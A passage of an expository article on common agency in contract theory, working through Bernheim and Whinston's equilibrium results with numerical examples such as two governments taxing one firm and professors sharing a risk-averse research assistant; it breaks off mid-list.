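# Common agency: contracts between several principals and one agent, their effect on welfare, and the difficulty of computing them

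## Several principals and one agent: the contracting problem

In common agency, several parties separately offer payments to the same person or firm to influence one decision. Economists call the paying parties principals and the decision-maker the agent. Ordinary contract theory has a single principal, such as an owner who hires a manager, and concerns how she should tie his pay to results when she cannot watch him work. With several principals, the agent responds to all of them at once, and each principal has to design her payments without control over what the others offer. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gave the subject its standard model.

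Their examples come from commerce, from government and from within firms. A merchandise agent or broker sells goods for several manufacturers, who each want a larger share of his marketing effort, even when their products are not close substitutes. Such agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion recorded in the 1972 Census of Wholesale Trade. State and federal governments both tax the same company's income and may prefer different balances between equity and efficiency. In a matrix organisation, where employees report along more than one line, a brand manager may answer to both the marketing and the financial vice-president, each of whom has some control over his pay. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) adds the example of rival interest groups that lobby one policymaker.

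Common agency requires more than disagreement among the principals. Shareholders of a public company disagree about its objectives, but they set the managers' pay collectively through corporate procedure, so Bernheim and Whinston treat them as a single principal. By contrast, tax authorities rarely coordinate to that degree, and competition law forbids manufacturers in the same industry from cooperating explicitly.

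### Intrinsic and delegated common agency

Bernheim and Whinston classified cases by how the agent got the right to decide. Agency is delegated when the principals voluntarily give him that right, as manufacturers do with a broker. It is intrinsic when he already has the right and others try to influence how he uses it, as with a taxpayer. Later writers kept the terms but distinguished the cases by which offers the agent may refuse. In Martimort and Stole (2008), *Market Participation under Delegated and Intrinsic Common Agency Games*, an agent under intrinsic common agency must accept all the contracts or none, while an agent under delegated common agency may choose among them. For example, a firm with one regulator for its output and another for its pollution can leave the industry, but it cannot opt out of just one regulator. A consumer facing two sellers may choose to buy from just one.

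The agent's right to choose which principals to deal with can change the result a great deal. Martimort and Stole illustrate this with sellers as the principals and a buyer as the agent. Buyers want up to two units of a good, their valuations per unit are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a unit costs 1 to make. A monopolist charges 5.50 a unit, and 45 per cent of buyers buy. If there are two sellers and the buyer may deal with either (the delegated case), competition drives the price down to 1, and 90 per cent buy. If the buyer must deal with both sellers or neither, each charges 7 and only 30 per cent buy, because neither seller takes into account the sales that the other loses when she raises her price. Martimort and Stole concede that this last case is contrived when the goods are substitutes. When the goods are useful only together, the freedom to refuse one seller is worthless, so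 the price is 7 in the delegated case too.

Intrinsic and delegated agency also differ in what the principals can do to one another. *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) studies principals who can observe the agent's choice and pay for it directly. Suppose one regulator offers a firm 10 to raise its output. Under intrinsic agency, a second regulator can cancel that offer by charging 10 for the same increase, since the firm must take both contracts and considers only the sum. Under delegated agency, the firm would accept the 10 and decline the charge.

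### The model

There are n principals, indexed by i. The agent has q possible actions, and action a costs him c(a). One of m outcomes follows, and outcome o has probability p(o|a) if he takes action a. Principal i values outcome o at v_i(o). The game has four steps.

1. The principals simultaneously and independently offer contracts. Principal i's contract fixes a payment t_i(o) to the agent for every outcome o.
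2. The agent sees all the offers and chooses an action, or declines to take part.
3. An outcome occurs, with the probabilities that belong to his action. Every principal observes the outcome, but none observes the action.
4. Each principal i receives v_i(o) and pays t_i(o).

The difficulty arises in the third step, because principals would like to pay for the action but can pay only for its uncertain result. Economists call this problem hidden action or moral hazard. Bernheim and Whinston note that the assumption that everybody sees the outcome is stronger than it looks, since a principal may then learn more than her own payoff.

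The agent does not care who pays him. Only the aggregate contract matters to him, that is, the sum t(o) of all the payments t_i(o) for each outcome. A risk-neutral agent, who cares about the average amount of money and not about its spread, chooses the action that maximises

Σ_o p(o|a) t(o) − c(a),

and principal i's expected payoff from that action is Σ_o p(o|a) [v_i(o) − t_i(o)]. The offers and the agent's response form an equilibrium when no principal could do better by changing her own contract while the others keep theirs.

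When we add the payoffs of all the principals and the agent, the payments cancel, leaving welfare, Σ_o p(o|a) v(o) − c(a), where v(o) is the sum of the principals' values for outcome o. Contracts therefore affect welfare only through the action the agent takes. For a given action, they only determine how welfare is divided among the principals and the agent.

Two benchmarks recur in the literature. The first best is the result that the parties would reach if the principals could observe the action and write it into the contract. The cooperative outcome, or second best, is the best result for principals who act as one but cannot observe the action. Since these principals pool their values into v and offer one contract t, the cooperative outcome is the solution to an ordinary problem with a single principal. Any gap between the two benchmarks comes from hidden action alone, and any further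 gap between the cooperative outcome and an equilibrium comes from the principals' failure to coordinate. Bernheim and Whinston's main theorems concern when that further gap opens.

### One principal, two actions

*Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) gives an instance small enough to solve by hand, then doubles it to study what principals gain by pooling two jobs. In the original instance, success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing.

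| | Probability of success | Cost to the agent | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 4/9 |

The first best is action 2, with welfare of 4/9. If the principal could see the action she would pay the agent 1/18 for it and keep the rest. Since she cannot, she must make success attractive enough for him to choose action 2 himself. Write t(S) for the payment after success and t(F) for the payment after failure, and let neither be negative. The cheapest contract that gets action 2 solves this problem:

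minimise 1/2 t(S) + 1/2 t(F)

subject to 1/2 t(S) + 1/2 t(F) − 1/18 ≥ 1/3 t(S) + 2/3 t(F), with t(S) ≥ 0 and t(F) ≥ 0.

The first line is the expected payment. The second requires that the agent earn at least as much from action 2 as from action 1, and it simplifies to t(S) − t(F) ≥ 1/3. Paying for failure only weakens the incentive, so the solution is t(F) = 0 and t(S) = 1/3. The principal pays 1/6 on average and keeps 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. The agent receives 1/6 and bears a cost of 1/18, for a net gain of 1/9.

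Under this contract the agent is indifferent, because action 1 would also give him 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The usual convention is that he then takes the action the principal prefers, since a tiny increase in the 1/3 would make him strictly prefer it.

The principal is indifferent too, because she could offer nothing, let the agent take action 1 and still keep 1/3. All the extra welfare from action 2 goes to the agent. Any increase in the cost of action 2 above 1/18 would make the principal prefer to offer nothing. At a cost of 1/12, for example, she would have to pay 1/2 on success to induce action 2, or 1/4 on average, which would leave her with only 1/4. The agent would then take action 1, which yields welfare of 1/3, although action 2 would yield 5/12. Hidden action can therefore reduce welfare even when there is only one principal.

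The problem above is a linear program: it minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. The same construction works for any number of actions and outcomes. For a given action a, it minimises Σ_o p(o|a) t(o) subject to

Σ_o p(o|a) t(o) − c(a) ≥ Σ_o p(o|a′) t(o) − c(a′) for every other action a′,

with every t(o) at least zero. That makes m unknown payments and q − 1 incentive constraints. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, credit the method to Grossman and Hart's work of 1983. One solves a program for each of the q actions, subtracts the cheapest expected payment from the expected value of the action, and takes the action with the largest difference. Some programs have no solution. This happens exactly when the agent could mix other actions so as to produce the same probabilities of every outcome at a lower average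 cost, since no payment on outcomes can then make him prefer the dearer way.

With more than two outcomes, the best contract is harder to guess. In an example from the same survey, the possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7. A free action always leads to the worthless outcome, an action of cost 1 leads to the other two with equal probability, and an action of cost 2 leads to the outcome worth 7 with probability 5/6 and to the outcome worth 1 otherwise. The best contract induces the action of cost 2 by paying 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the outcome worth 1. Although the principal values the outcome worth 1, it is three times as likely after the action of cost 1 as after the action of cost 2, so paying for it would reward the agent for the wrong choice.

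### Selling the project, and why modellers forbid it

The results in these examples depend largely on the restriction to non-negative payments. Suppose the principal in the two-action instance may charge the agent. She sells him the project for 4/9, its highest possible welfare, and he keeps whatever it produces. As a contract, this is t(S) = 1 − 4/9 = 5/9 and t(F) = −4/9. Action 2 gives the agent 1/2 − 1/18 − 4/9 = 0, and action 1 gives him 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. He takes action 2 and breaks even, and the principal collects the full 4/9, as she would if she could observe his action.

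The solution works for any risk-neutral agent whom the principal can charge, and Bernheim and Whinston proved that principals who do not cooperate can also reach the first best with such an agent. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, call the solution trivial but unrealistic. In the instance, the project fails half the time, and the agent has then lost the 4/9 he paid for it as well as his cost of 1/18. Few employees could or would accept that from a much richer employer.

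Modellers exclude it in one of two ways. One is to make the agent risk-averse, so that he demands extra pay for bearing an uncertain income, which the principal has to weigh against the incentive. Bernheim and Whinston's results on inefficiency rest on this assumption. The other, which most computer scientists prefer, is to keep the agent risk-neutral and impose limited liability, meaning that he never has to pay a principal. In the instance, limited liability lowers the principal's share from 4/9 to 1/3 and gives the agent the remaining 1/9. It also removes the distinction between intrinsic and delegated agency from the hidden-action model, since an agent who can never owe anything has no reason to turn a contract down.

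### When a contract is hard to compute

Computer scientists took up contract theory because many of its applications, such as freelance platforms and, more recently, delegating tasks to AI agents, involve too many actions and outcomes to work through by hand. They study how the time needed to find a contract grows with the size of the problem.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. If an algorithm takes m³ steps, doubling m multiplies its running time by eight. If it takes 2^m steps, doubling m squares the running time, and even a much faster machine can handle only slightly larger inputs. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the method of solving one program per action also runs in polynomial time.

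NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy to solve.

Both notions depend on how the input is written. If it lists every outcome with its value and its probability under each action, a problem with 10 actions and 100 outcomes has 1,000 probabilities, and the linear programs are of similar size. But many problems have a much shorter description. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) consider a company that hires an agent to sell its products, where an outcome is the set of products the agent sells. With 30 products there are 2^30 such sets, more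 than a billion. If each product sells independently, however, a problem with five levels of effort takes only 150 probabilities, 30 profit margins and five costs to describe. The linear program still has one unknown payment for every set of products, so its size is exponential in the length of the short description.

This does not prove that the problem is hard, because a faster method might exist. Some optimal contract always has at most q − 1 payments above zero, so with five actions the company needs to reward only four of the billion outcomes. But those outcomes are hard to find. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that computing the optimal contract is NP-hard with three or more actions. The problem becomes easier if we assume that the agent will take a recommended action even when another would pay him slightly more, up to some tolerance. For any fixed number of actions, an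 algorithm can then find a contract at least as good for the principal as the exact optimum, in time polynomial in the number of products and the inverse of the tolerance. When the number of actions can also grow, even getting within a constant factor of the exact optimum is NP-hard.

Having several principals can cause the same exponential growth in the number of outcomes, even without a long list of products. If 20 clients each have a separate job with one contractor, and each job can succeed or fail, there are 2^20 joint outcomes, about a million, although 20 small tables describe them all. If all the clients instead care about the same outcome, drawn from a short list, each additional client adds only one column of values.

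## Two governments taxing one firm: the Bernheim-Whinston equilibrium

A firm taxed by two governments cares about its total tax bill, so each government needs to consider the other's tax when setting its own. Bernheim and Whinston suggested keeping this situation in mind when reading their 1986 paper. Several levels of government want to raise revenue from a firm and influence what it does, for example to make it pollute less. They cannot observe its activities directly, and they must leave it enough profit to stay in business. In the model's notation, a positive payment t_i(o) is a subsidy and a negative one is a tax.

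Suppose a firm with an old factory in one region tries to build a new plant in another. If the plant succeeds, all production moves there. Each pair of numbers below lists failure first, then success. Government 1 runs the new plant's region and values the outcomes at (0, 10). Government 2 runs the old factory's region and values them at (4, 0). The firm sells in both regions, so it must deal with both tax authorities unless it closes, in which case everyone gets nothing.

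| | Probability of success | Cost to the firm | Governments' expected value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.2 | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| High effort | 0.8 | 2 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

High effort gives higher welfare, but the governments disagree about it because it raises government 1's expected value from 2 to 8 and lowers government 2's from 3.2 to 0.8.

### Undoing the other offers

Like the two regulators in the previous section, each government can cancel the other's offer. If government 2 taxes success by 3, for example, government 1 can add 3 to its own subsidy for success. Bernheim and Whinston therefore divided a principal's problem into two steps. She first cancels all the others' offers, then chooses the aggregate contract that the agent will face.

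Write t_(−i) for the sum of the other principals' payments, and E_a[·] for the average over outcomes when the agent takes action a. To bring the aggregate contract to t, principal i has to offer t_i = t − t_(−i). Her expected payoff is then

E_a[v_i + t_(−i) − t].

It is as though she paid the whole of t herself and collected everything that the others offer.

The other principals' offers affect how much a principal gains from each aggregate contract, but not which aggregate contracts she can bring about. Every principal therefore chooses from the same set of pairs (a, t), those in which the agent would accept t and respond with action a. In equilibrium, the chosen pair must be the best in the set for every principal, since any principal who preferred another could bring it about on her own. Martimort and colleagues trace this argument to Bernheim and Whinston and call it the aggregate concurrence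 principle. *Representing equilibrium aggregates in aggregate games with applications to common agency* (Martimort and Stole, 2012) extends the method to the wider class of games in which a player's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on an aggregate of all players' strategies.

### One condition for an equilibrium

If the pair (a0, t0) is the best choice for every principal, it also maximises the sum of their objectives. In that sum, the values v_i add up to v, and −t appears n times. Each principal's payments appear in the totals that the n − 1 others face, so the terms t_(−i) add up to (n − 1)t0. An equilibrium pair (a0, t0) must therefore maximise

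E_a[v + (n − 1)t0 − n·t]

over all the pairs (a, t) that the agent would go along with. The principals must also want him to take part. If they would get r in total when he declines, then E_a0[v − t0] must be at least r.

Bernheim and Whinston's Lemma 1 is that these two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. To prove sufficiency, they constructed the offers. Let v_(−i) be the sum of the other principals' values, and let principal i offer

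t_i = [(n − 1)v_i − v_(−i) + t0] / n.

These offers add up to t0. Substituting them into principal i's objective turns v_i + t_(−i) into [v + (n − 1)t0]/n, which is the same for every principal. Each principal's objective is then 1/n of the joint expression above, so a pair that maximises the joint expression is the best choice for each of them.

Because t0 appears in the expression that it has to maximise, one cannot simply solve for it. One has to propose a candidate and check it. The expression is easier to interpret in the form

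E_a[v − t] + (n − 1) E_a[t0 − t].

Principals who cooperate maximise only the first term. The second term measures how much less a contract costs than t0. Its weight grows with the number of principals, because each counts the full saving on the agent's pay as her own.

### The two governments' offers

If the governments cooperated, they could sell the firm the whole project for 6.8, the highest welfare the project can produce. The aggregate contract would be t* = (4 − 6.8, 10 − 6.8) = (−2.8, 3.2). Under this contract the firm would break even with high effort, since 0.2 × (−2.8) + 0.8 × 3.2 − 2 = 0, and lose 1.6 with low effort.

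We can check whether the governments also reach this result when they act separately by replacing t0 with t* in Lemma 1. With two principals, the expression is v + t* − 2t. The governments must pay at least 2 for high effort, because the firm would otherwise close. With a payment of 2, the expression equals 10.8 − 4 = 6.8. Low effort requires no payment and gives 3.6. High effort under t* is therefore an equilibrium outcome, and the formula for the offers gives the following.

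| | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 values the outcome at | 0 | 10 |
| Government 1 pays the firm | −3.4 | 6.6 |
| Government 1 nets | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Government 2 values the outcome at | 4 | 0 |
| Government 2 pays the firm | 0.6 | −3.4 |
| Government 2 nets | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| The firm receives in total | −2.8 | 3.2 |

Each government nets 3.4 whether the plant succeeds or fails, and neither can do better by changing its offer. If government 1 undoes government 2's offer, it has 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 after failure and 10 − 3.4 = 6.6 after success, before it pays the firm. High effort is then worth 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 6.6 − 2 = 3.4 to it, and low effort is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 6.6 = 1.8. If government 2 undoes government 1's offer, it has the same amounts, 4 − 3.4 = 0.6 after failure and 0 + 6.6 = 6.6 after success. It therefore also wants high effort, even though it loses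 the old factory if the plant succeeds.

Bernheim and Whinston explained the offers as side payments between the principals that pass through the agent. Each principal gives every other principal 1/n of her value for the outcome. Here government 1 gives half of (0, 10) and government 2 gives half of (4, 0), leaving each with (2, 5). They then split the aggregate contract equally, at (−1.4, 1.6) each. Government 1's offer of (−3.4, 6.6) is the (0, 5) it gives away, minus the (2, 0) it receives, plus its (−1.4, 1.6) share of the contract. After success, the firm collects 6.6 from government 1, pays 3.4 of it to government 2 in tax, and keeps 3.2.

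An open agreement between the governments beforehand would not change the outcome. If government 1 promised government 2 a payment of 3 on success, their values would become (0, 7) and (4, 3), but the sum v would still be (4, 10), and Lemma 1 depends only on that sum.

### An almost indeterminate split

The formula splits the 6.8 evenly, but nothing in the model requires an even split. If government 1 demands 2 more from the firm in both outcomes and government 2 pays it 2 more in both, the offers become (−5.4, 4.6) and (2.6, −1.4). The firm faces the same aggregate contract and makes the same choice, but government 1 now nets 5.4 and government 2 nets 1.4.

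Government 2 cannot do better. The firm just breaks even, so if government 2 reduced its payments, the firm would close and government 2 would get nothing. The same holds for any division that leaves each government with at least zero. In general, adding a fixed amount to each principal's offer preserves the equilibrium, provided that the amounts sum to zero and no principal falls below what she would get without the agent. The model does not determine anyone's share beyond that minimum.

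The division is much more definite if the firm can refuse one government and accept the other. Given the offers in the table, it would sign with government 1 alone and make 0.2 × (−3.4) + 0.8 × 6.6 − 2 = 2.6 instead of nothing. In *Reform for Sale* (2023), Lefebvre and Martimort found a single equilibrium division for delegated agency with a risk-neutral agent, unrestricted payments, and two principals with opposed interests. Each principal gets the highest welfare that all the parties could produce together, minus the highest welfare that the agent and the other principal could produce without her.

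In the example, the firm and government 1 could produce 6 on their own, and the firm and government 2 could produce 3.2. Government 1 therefore gets 6.8 − 3.2 = 3.6, government 2 gets 6.8 − 6 = 0.8, and the firm keeps 2.4. The firm still chooses high effort, so its right to refuse one of the governments affects only how the money is divided.

### The cheapest contract for the chosen action

Under Theorem 1 of the 1986 paper, whichever action the agent takes in equilibrium, the aggregate contract is the cheapest one that would get him to take it. This rules out one kind of waste that could conceivably arise when competing principals give the agent conflicting incentives.

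The result follows from Lemma 1. With the action fixed at a0, the contract t affects only the last term of E_a0[v + (n − 1)t0 − n·t], so maximising the expression means minimising the expected payment. In the example, if the governments' payments for high effort averaged 2.5, either government could lower its payments by 0.5 in both outcomes and keep the difference, and the firm would still choose high effort.

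Theorem 1 also gives a practical way to find the equilibria. Let C(a) be the cheapest expected payment that induces action a. Action a0 can arise in equilibrium if, for some cheapest contract t0 that induces it, and for every other action a,

E_a0[v + (n − 1)t0] − n·C(a0) ≥ E_a[v + (n − 1)t0] − n·C(a),

and the principals would rather have it than lose the agent. Bernheim and Whinston observed that this is simple to check once one has solved the single principal's problem. When an instance lists all its actions and outcomes and the agent is risk-neutral, the previous section's method of one linear program per action gives the costs C(a). The remaining conditions are linear in the payments t0(o), so one more linear program per action settles which actions can arise. Competition among the principals does not make this problem hard.

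In the example, both effort levels pass the test. For low effort, take t0 = (0, 0). The left side is 5.2, and the right side, for high effort, is 8.8 − 2 × 2 = 4.8. The formula gives offers of (−2, 5) and (2, −5). These cancel, so the firm neither pays nor receives anything and chooses low effort. The offers act as implicit side payments between the governments, leaving each with half of the total value, or 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 in expectation. A government that undid the other's offer and induced high effort would expect 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2.4, because it would get half of the 3.6 that high effort adds but pay the whole cost of 2. Neither government therefore changes its offer, although high effort would raise welfare from 5.2 to 6.8.

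This equilibrium exists because effort can take only two levels. In Lefebvre and Martimort's model, a policymaker's effort varies continuously and determines the probability that a reform passes. They found that every equilibrium of that model is efficient when payments are unrestricted. Each interest group offers what the outcome is worth to it minus a fixed amount, as both governments do in the table above. Bernheim and Whinston studied such offers in their other 1986 paper, where the principals can observe the agent's decision.

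### When separate principals do as well as cooperating ones

The two governments could leave the low-effort equilibrium if they changed their offers together. Theorem 2 therefore concerns strong equilibria, from which no group of principals can gain by deviating jointly. Bernheim and Whinston proved that if any one of three conditions holds, a strong equilibrium exists and every strong equilibrium yields the cooperative outcome.

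- The agent is risk-neutral, as the firm is here.
- The agent's favourite action is also the principals' favourite as a group. A flat payment then secures it, because he needs no incentive, only enough money to take part.
- The agent does not care which action he takes. One flat payment is then the cheapest way to get any of them, and the cooperative outcome is the only one that can arise in any equilibrium, strong or not.

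In the last two cases the agent may be risk-averse. Under all three conditions, cooperating principals would reach the first best even though they cannot see the action. When hidden action keeps cooperating principals from the first best, as it usually does with a risk-averse agent, separate principals generally do even worse.

To see why the conditions work, suppose the principals make the offers constructed above, with the cooperative contract t* in the place of t0, and k of them consider deviating together. When we undo the offers of the other n − k principals and simplify, the group's objective is

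(k/n) E_a[v − t] + ((n − k)/n) E_a[t* − t].

The cooperative outcome maximises the first term by definition. The second term is zero at the cooperative outcome, and it could be positive elsewhere only if the group found an acceptable contract that cost less than t* for the same action. Each of the three conditions rules out such a contract. With a risk-neutral agent, for example, t* pays him no more than his cost for any action, and he would reject any contract that paid him less. Since the cooperative outcome maximises both terms, no group wants to leave it. For the group of all the principals, k = n and only the first term remains, so the governments' low-effort equilibrium cannot be strong.

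Suppose government 2 loses as much from success as government 1 gains, so that their values for success and failure are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The total is 10 either way, so the best joint policy is to pay the firm nothing and let it make the least effort. The formula gives offers of (5, −5) and (−5, 5). These cancel, and each government nets 5 in both outcomes. Neither loses money by competing, and this would be true even if the firm were risk-averse, since its income is certain.

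### The assumptions behind the result

The derivation of Lemma 1 adds up the principals' objectives, which is valid only if every principal is risk-neutral. The same assumption helps in continuous-time models. *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (Mastrolia and Ren, 2017) describes several crop-owners who pay one beekeeper to pollinate their fields and cannot see how he distributes his hives. The equilibrium conditions form a system of linked differential equations, one for each principal. When the principals are risk-neutral, one can solve the system by first solving the problem of a single principal who stands for all of them.

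Every principal must also see the outcome, because otherwise she cannot undo payments that depend on it or make the agent's pay reflect her own interest. If government 2 valued failure at 8 instead of 4, low effort would be efficient, with welfare of 8.4 against 7.6 for high effort. But if government 2 could not tell whether the plant had succeeded, it could offer the firm only a fixed sum, which does not affect effort. Government 1 would then induce high effort, which is worth 6 to it after paying the firm's cost, compared with 2 for low effort.

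Bernheim and Whinston also assumed that any principal can stop the agent from taking part, as a government can with a high enough tax, though they noted that the results could be restated without this assumption. Because of it, each principal's equilibrium payoff must be at least what she would get if the agent did not take part. It also means there is always an equilibrium in which the agent does not take part. If both governments demand a tax of 100 in every outcome, for example, neither can profitably offset the other's tax, and the firm closes. The theorems concern only equilibria in which the agent takes part.

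The most important assumption for applications is that payments can be negative. This clearly holds for a tax authority, which collects money from the firm. Lefebvre and Martimort object to the assumption in politics, where a policymaker would have to compensate a lobby whenever the reform went against it and would probably refuse. They therefore impose limited liability on the agent's total pay, so that the total cannot be negative. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) uses the same restriction, which still lets the agent pay one principal with money from another. The governments' contract would violate this restriction because the firm pays 2.8 on balance after failure.

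Limited liability leaves the agent some profit, as it did with one principal, and his profit rises with his effort. Cooperating principals accept less than the first-best effort to limit that profit. Separate principals can still undo one another's offers, since only the total matters to the agent, but each now treats all of his extra profit as her own expense. If an effort that succeeds with probability e costs the agent an amount proportional to e², Lefebvre and Martimort's equations imply that cooperating principals get half of the first-best effort and n separate principals get 1/(n + 1) of it, or a third when there are two.

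The undoing argument fails under a stricter rule that forbids any individual principal from charging the agent, because a principal can then add to the incentives that others have created but cannot cancel them. Government 2 could still reward the firm for failure, but it could not tax success.

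## Several employers and one risk-averse worker: why effort falls as principals are added

The two governments could reach the first best because the firm was risk-neutral. Most workers are risk-averse, and Bernheim and Whinston showed why separate principals then usually fall short of the cooperative outcome.

### A shared research assistant

Suppose several professors share a research assistant, an example from the lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009). They cannot see his effort e, but they all see his output y, which equals e plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance s². Effort costs him ce²/2, where c is now a constant. Professor i values each unit of output at V_i, and V is the sum of these values. She pays him a fixed amount f_i plus β_i per unit of output. The assistant responds to the totals, f = Σf_i and β = Σβ_i, and we call β the total slope.

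He values an uncertain income at its average minus r/2 times its variance, where r measures his dislike of risk. The variance of his pay is β²s², so the job is worth

f + βe − ce²/2 − rs²β²/2

to him. The last term is the risk premium, the extra average pay he needs to put up with the uncertainty. He works until another unit of effort costs him as much as it earns, which gives e = β/c.

Professor i can bring about any total slope by changing her own, and she sets the fixed pay so that the assistant is just willing to stay. She therefore collects her value of the output and everything her colleagues pay, and bears the full cost of his effort and the full risk premium. Another unit of effort brings her V_i + β_(−i), where β_(−i) is the sum of the other slopes. It costs β in work. It also requires a total slope that is higher by c, which adds rcs²β to the risk premium. She stops where the gain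 equals the cost, at

β_i = V_i − rcs²β.

Each professor offers her own value of a unit of output minus the whole marginal cost of risk. When we add up the n offers, that cost comes off n times:

β = V − n·rcs²β, so β = V/(1 + n·rcs²).

Cooperating professors would deduct it once and set β = V/(1 + rcs²). Lefebvre and Martimort derive the same formula for interest groups, with c = 1. They justify considering only linear contracts by treating the model as a simplified version of a dynamic one in which linear contracts are optimal.

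With V = c = 1 and rs² = 0.5, effort equals the total slope. In the table, welfare is average output minus the cost of effort and the risk premium.

| Professors | Total slope and effort | Output minus cost of effort | Risk premium | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number who cooperate | 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
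| 10 | 1/6 | 0.153 | 0.007 | 0.146 |

If the professors could see the assistant's effort, they would pay him a fixed wage for an effort of 1, and welfare would be 0.5. With one professor, hidden action therefore lowers welfare by 0.167. Having two professors instead of one adds 0.021 to this loss, and having ten adds 0.188, which is more than the loss from hidden action. As the number of professors grows, the assistant is better insured, but welfare falls because he produces so little.

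The table divides the same total value among more and more professors. If each new professor instead added a value of 1, effort would rise with the number of professors but never exceed 2. Ten professors would get an effort of 1.67, compared with 6.67 if they cooperated.

### Professors who penalise output they value

A professor whose own value is below rcs²β offers a negative slope. Lefebvre and Martimort give an example in which two principals value a unit of output at 1 and 5, again with c = 1 and rs² = 0.5. If the assistant must work for both or neither, the total slope is 6/2 = 3. The first professor offers 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the second offers 3.5. The first professor benefits from his work but charges him 0.5 per unit of output in return for a fixed sum. In effect she sells him insurance, and the second professor bears most of the loss in output.

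This arrangement is no longer an equilibrium if the assistant may refuse one of the contracts, because the second professor can then raise her slope very slightly and he will prefer to work for her alone. Lefebvre and Martimort found that in every equilibrium of the delegated version he accepts only her contract, with a slope of 2. The first professor's rejected offer still deters the second from raising her slope. For example, the first may offer a fixed payment of 17 and charge him 10 per unit of output, which he would accept alongside any steeper contract from her colleague. For the risk-neutral firm, the right to refuse one government affected only how the parties divided the money, but here the right to refuse lowers effort from 3 to 2. Cooperating professors would choose 4. If the principals' values are similar enough and rs² is below 1, the agent accepts every contract and the formula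 above holds.

### Why the cooperative contract does not survive

Suppose two professors each value a unit of output at 1/2 and agree to pay their shared assistant 1/3 each per unit, for a combined slope of 2/3, the cooperative level. The first professor can gain by cutting her slope to 2/9. The assistant's effort then drops to 5/9, and she loses output worth 0.056 to her. She also has to raise his fixed pay by 0.034 to keep him, but she saves 0.099 in performance pay. She gains a net 0.009, and her colleague loses 0.019.

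Bernheim and Whinston's Theorem 3 extends this argument to contracts of any shape. Suppose that, starting from the cooperative contract, the agent's pay is raised slightly after a bad outcome and lowered after a good one, so that he is as well off as before. Extra money is worth more to a risk-averse agent when his pay is low, so the average payment falls by a small amount δ. He also changes his action, which reduces the principals' joint payoff. The two effects must cancel, since otherwise cooperating principals would already have changed the contract. But a principal who makes the change on her own keeps all the saving. If we consider each of the n principals making the change alone, their savings add up to nδ and their losses to only δ. At least one principal therefore wants to deviate, so the cooperative contract cannot be an equilibrium.

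The proof assumes that the agent's action changes smoothly with his pay and that the cooperative contract exposes him to some risk. Theorem 2 covers the cases in which hidden action causes no loss when the principals cooperate. So if the agent responds smoothly, competition among principals causes a loss exactly when hidden action would cause one even if they cooperated.

Theorem 3 does not establish whether the agent does too much or too little. Theorem 4 covers an agent who chooses a level of effort, on the condition that the cheapest way to get slightly more effort is to add most to the payments that are already highest. This condition holds when more effort requires steeper pay, and so more risk. Under it, a small increase from the equilibrium effort would raise the principals' joint payoff. If that payoff is also concave in effort, meaning that each further increase adds less than the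 one before, equilibrium effort is below the cooperative level. Bernheim and Whinston explain the result as free-riding, since each of the n principals weighs 1/n of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost of inducing it. A similar distortion arises when the agent's cost is private information.

### When effort comes in steps

If the agent has only a few possible actions, a small change in pay may not alter his choice, and the argument for Theorem 3 fails. Bernheim and Whinston observe that separate principals can then reach the cooperative outcome if the cooperative action is worth sufficiently more than any other.

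Suppose the assistant succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.2 if he does not. His utility from pay t is √t, hard work lowers his utility by 3, and he could earn 100 elsewhere. If the professors could see his effort, they would pay him 169 for hard work, since √169 − 3 = √100. Because they cannot see it, the cheapest contract that gets him to work hard pays 196 after success and 81 after failure. This averages 173, including a risk premium of 4. If they do not want hard work, they can pay him a flat 100.

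Let G be the amount by which hard work raises the professors' total expected value. It is efficient when G is at least 69. Cooperating professors will pay for it when G is at least 73. To see when n separate professors can sustain it, we apply the equilibrium condition from the previous section. Under the contract for hard work, the assistant's average pay would be 173 if he worked hard and 104 if he did not, a difference of 69. The condition is therefore

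G + 69(n − 1) ≥ 73n, or G ≥ 69 + 4n.

Each additional professor raises the threshold by the full risk premium of 4. If G is 80, two professors can get the assistant to work hard, as they would if they cooperated, but three cannot. Even two may fail because, by the same test, an equilibrium without hard work exists whenever G is at most 73n.

At least one of the two equilibria always exists in this example, because 69 + 4n is never more than 73n. Theorem 5 generalises this to any risk-averse agent with two actions. Existence matters because Theorem 3 shows only that the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, which would also be true if there were no equilibrium at all. In the example, there is an equilibrium with three professors and a G of 80, and the assistant does not work hard in it.

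With more actions, the existence question is harder. One can take a candidate action, find its cheapest contract, and work out which action the principals would then want. An equilibrium is a candidate that leads back to itself. For two professors in the linear model, a slope of 2/3 leads to 5/9, which leads to 14/27, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium slope of 1/2. In Theorem 6, Bernheim and Whinston used a fixed-point theorem to show that such a candidate exists if

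- the cheapest contract varies continuously with the action,
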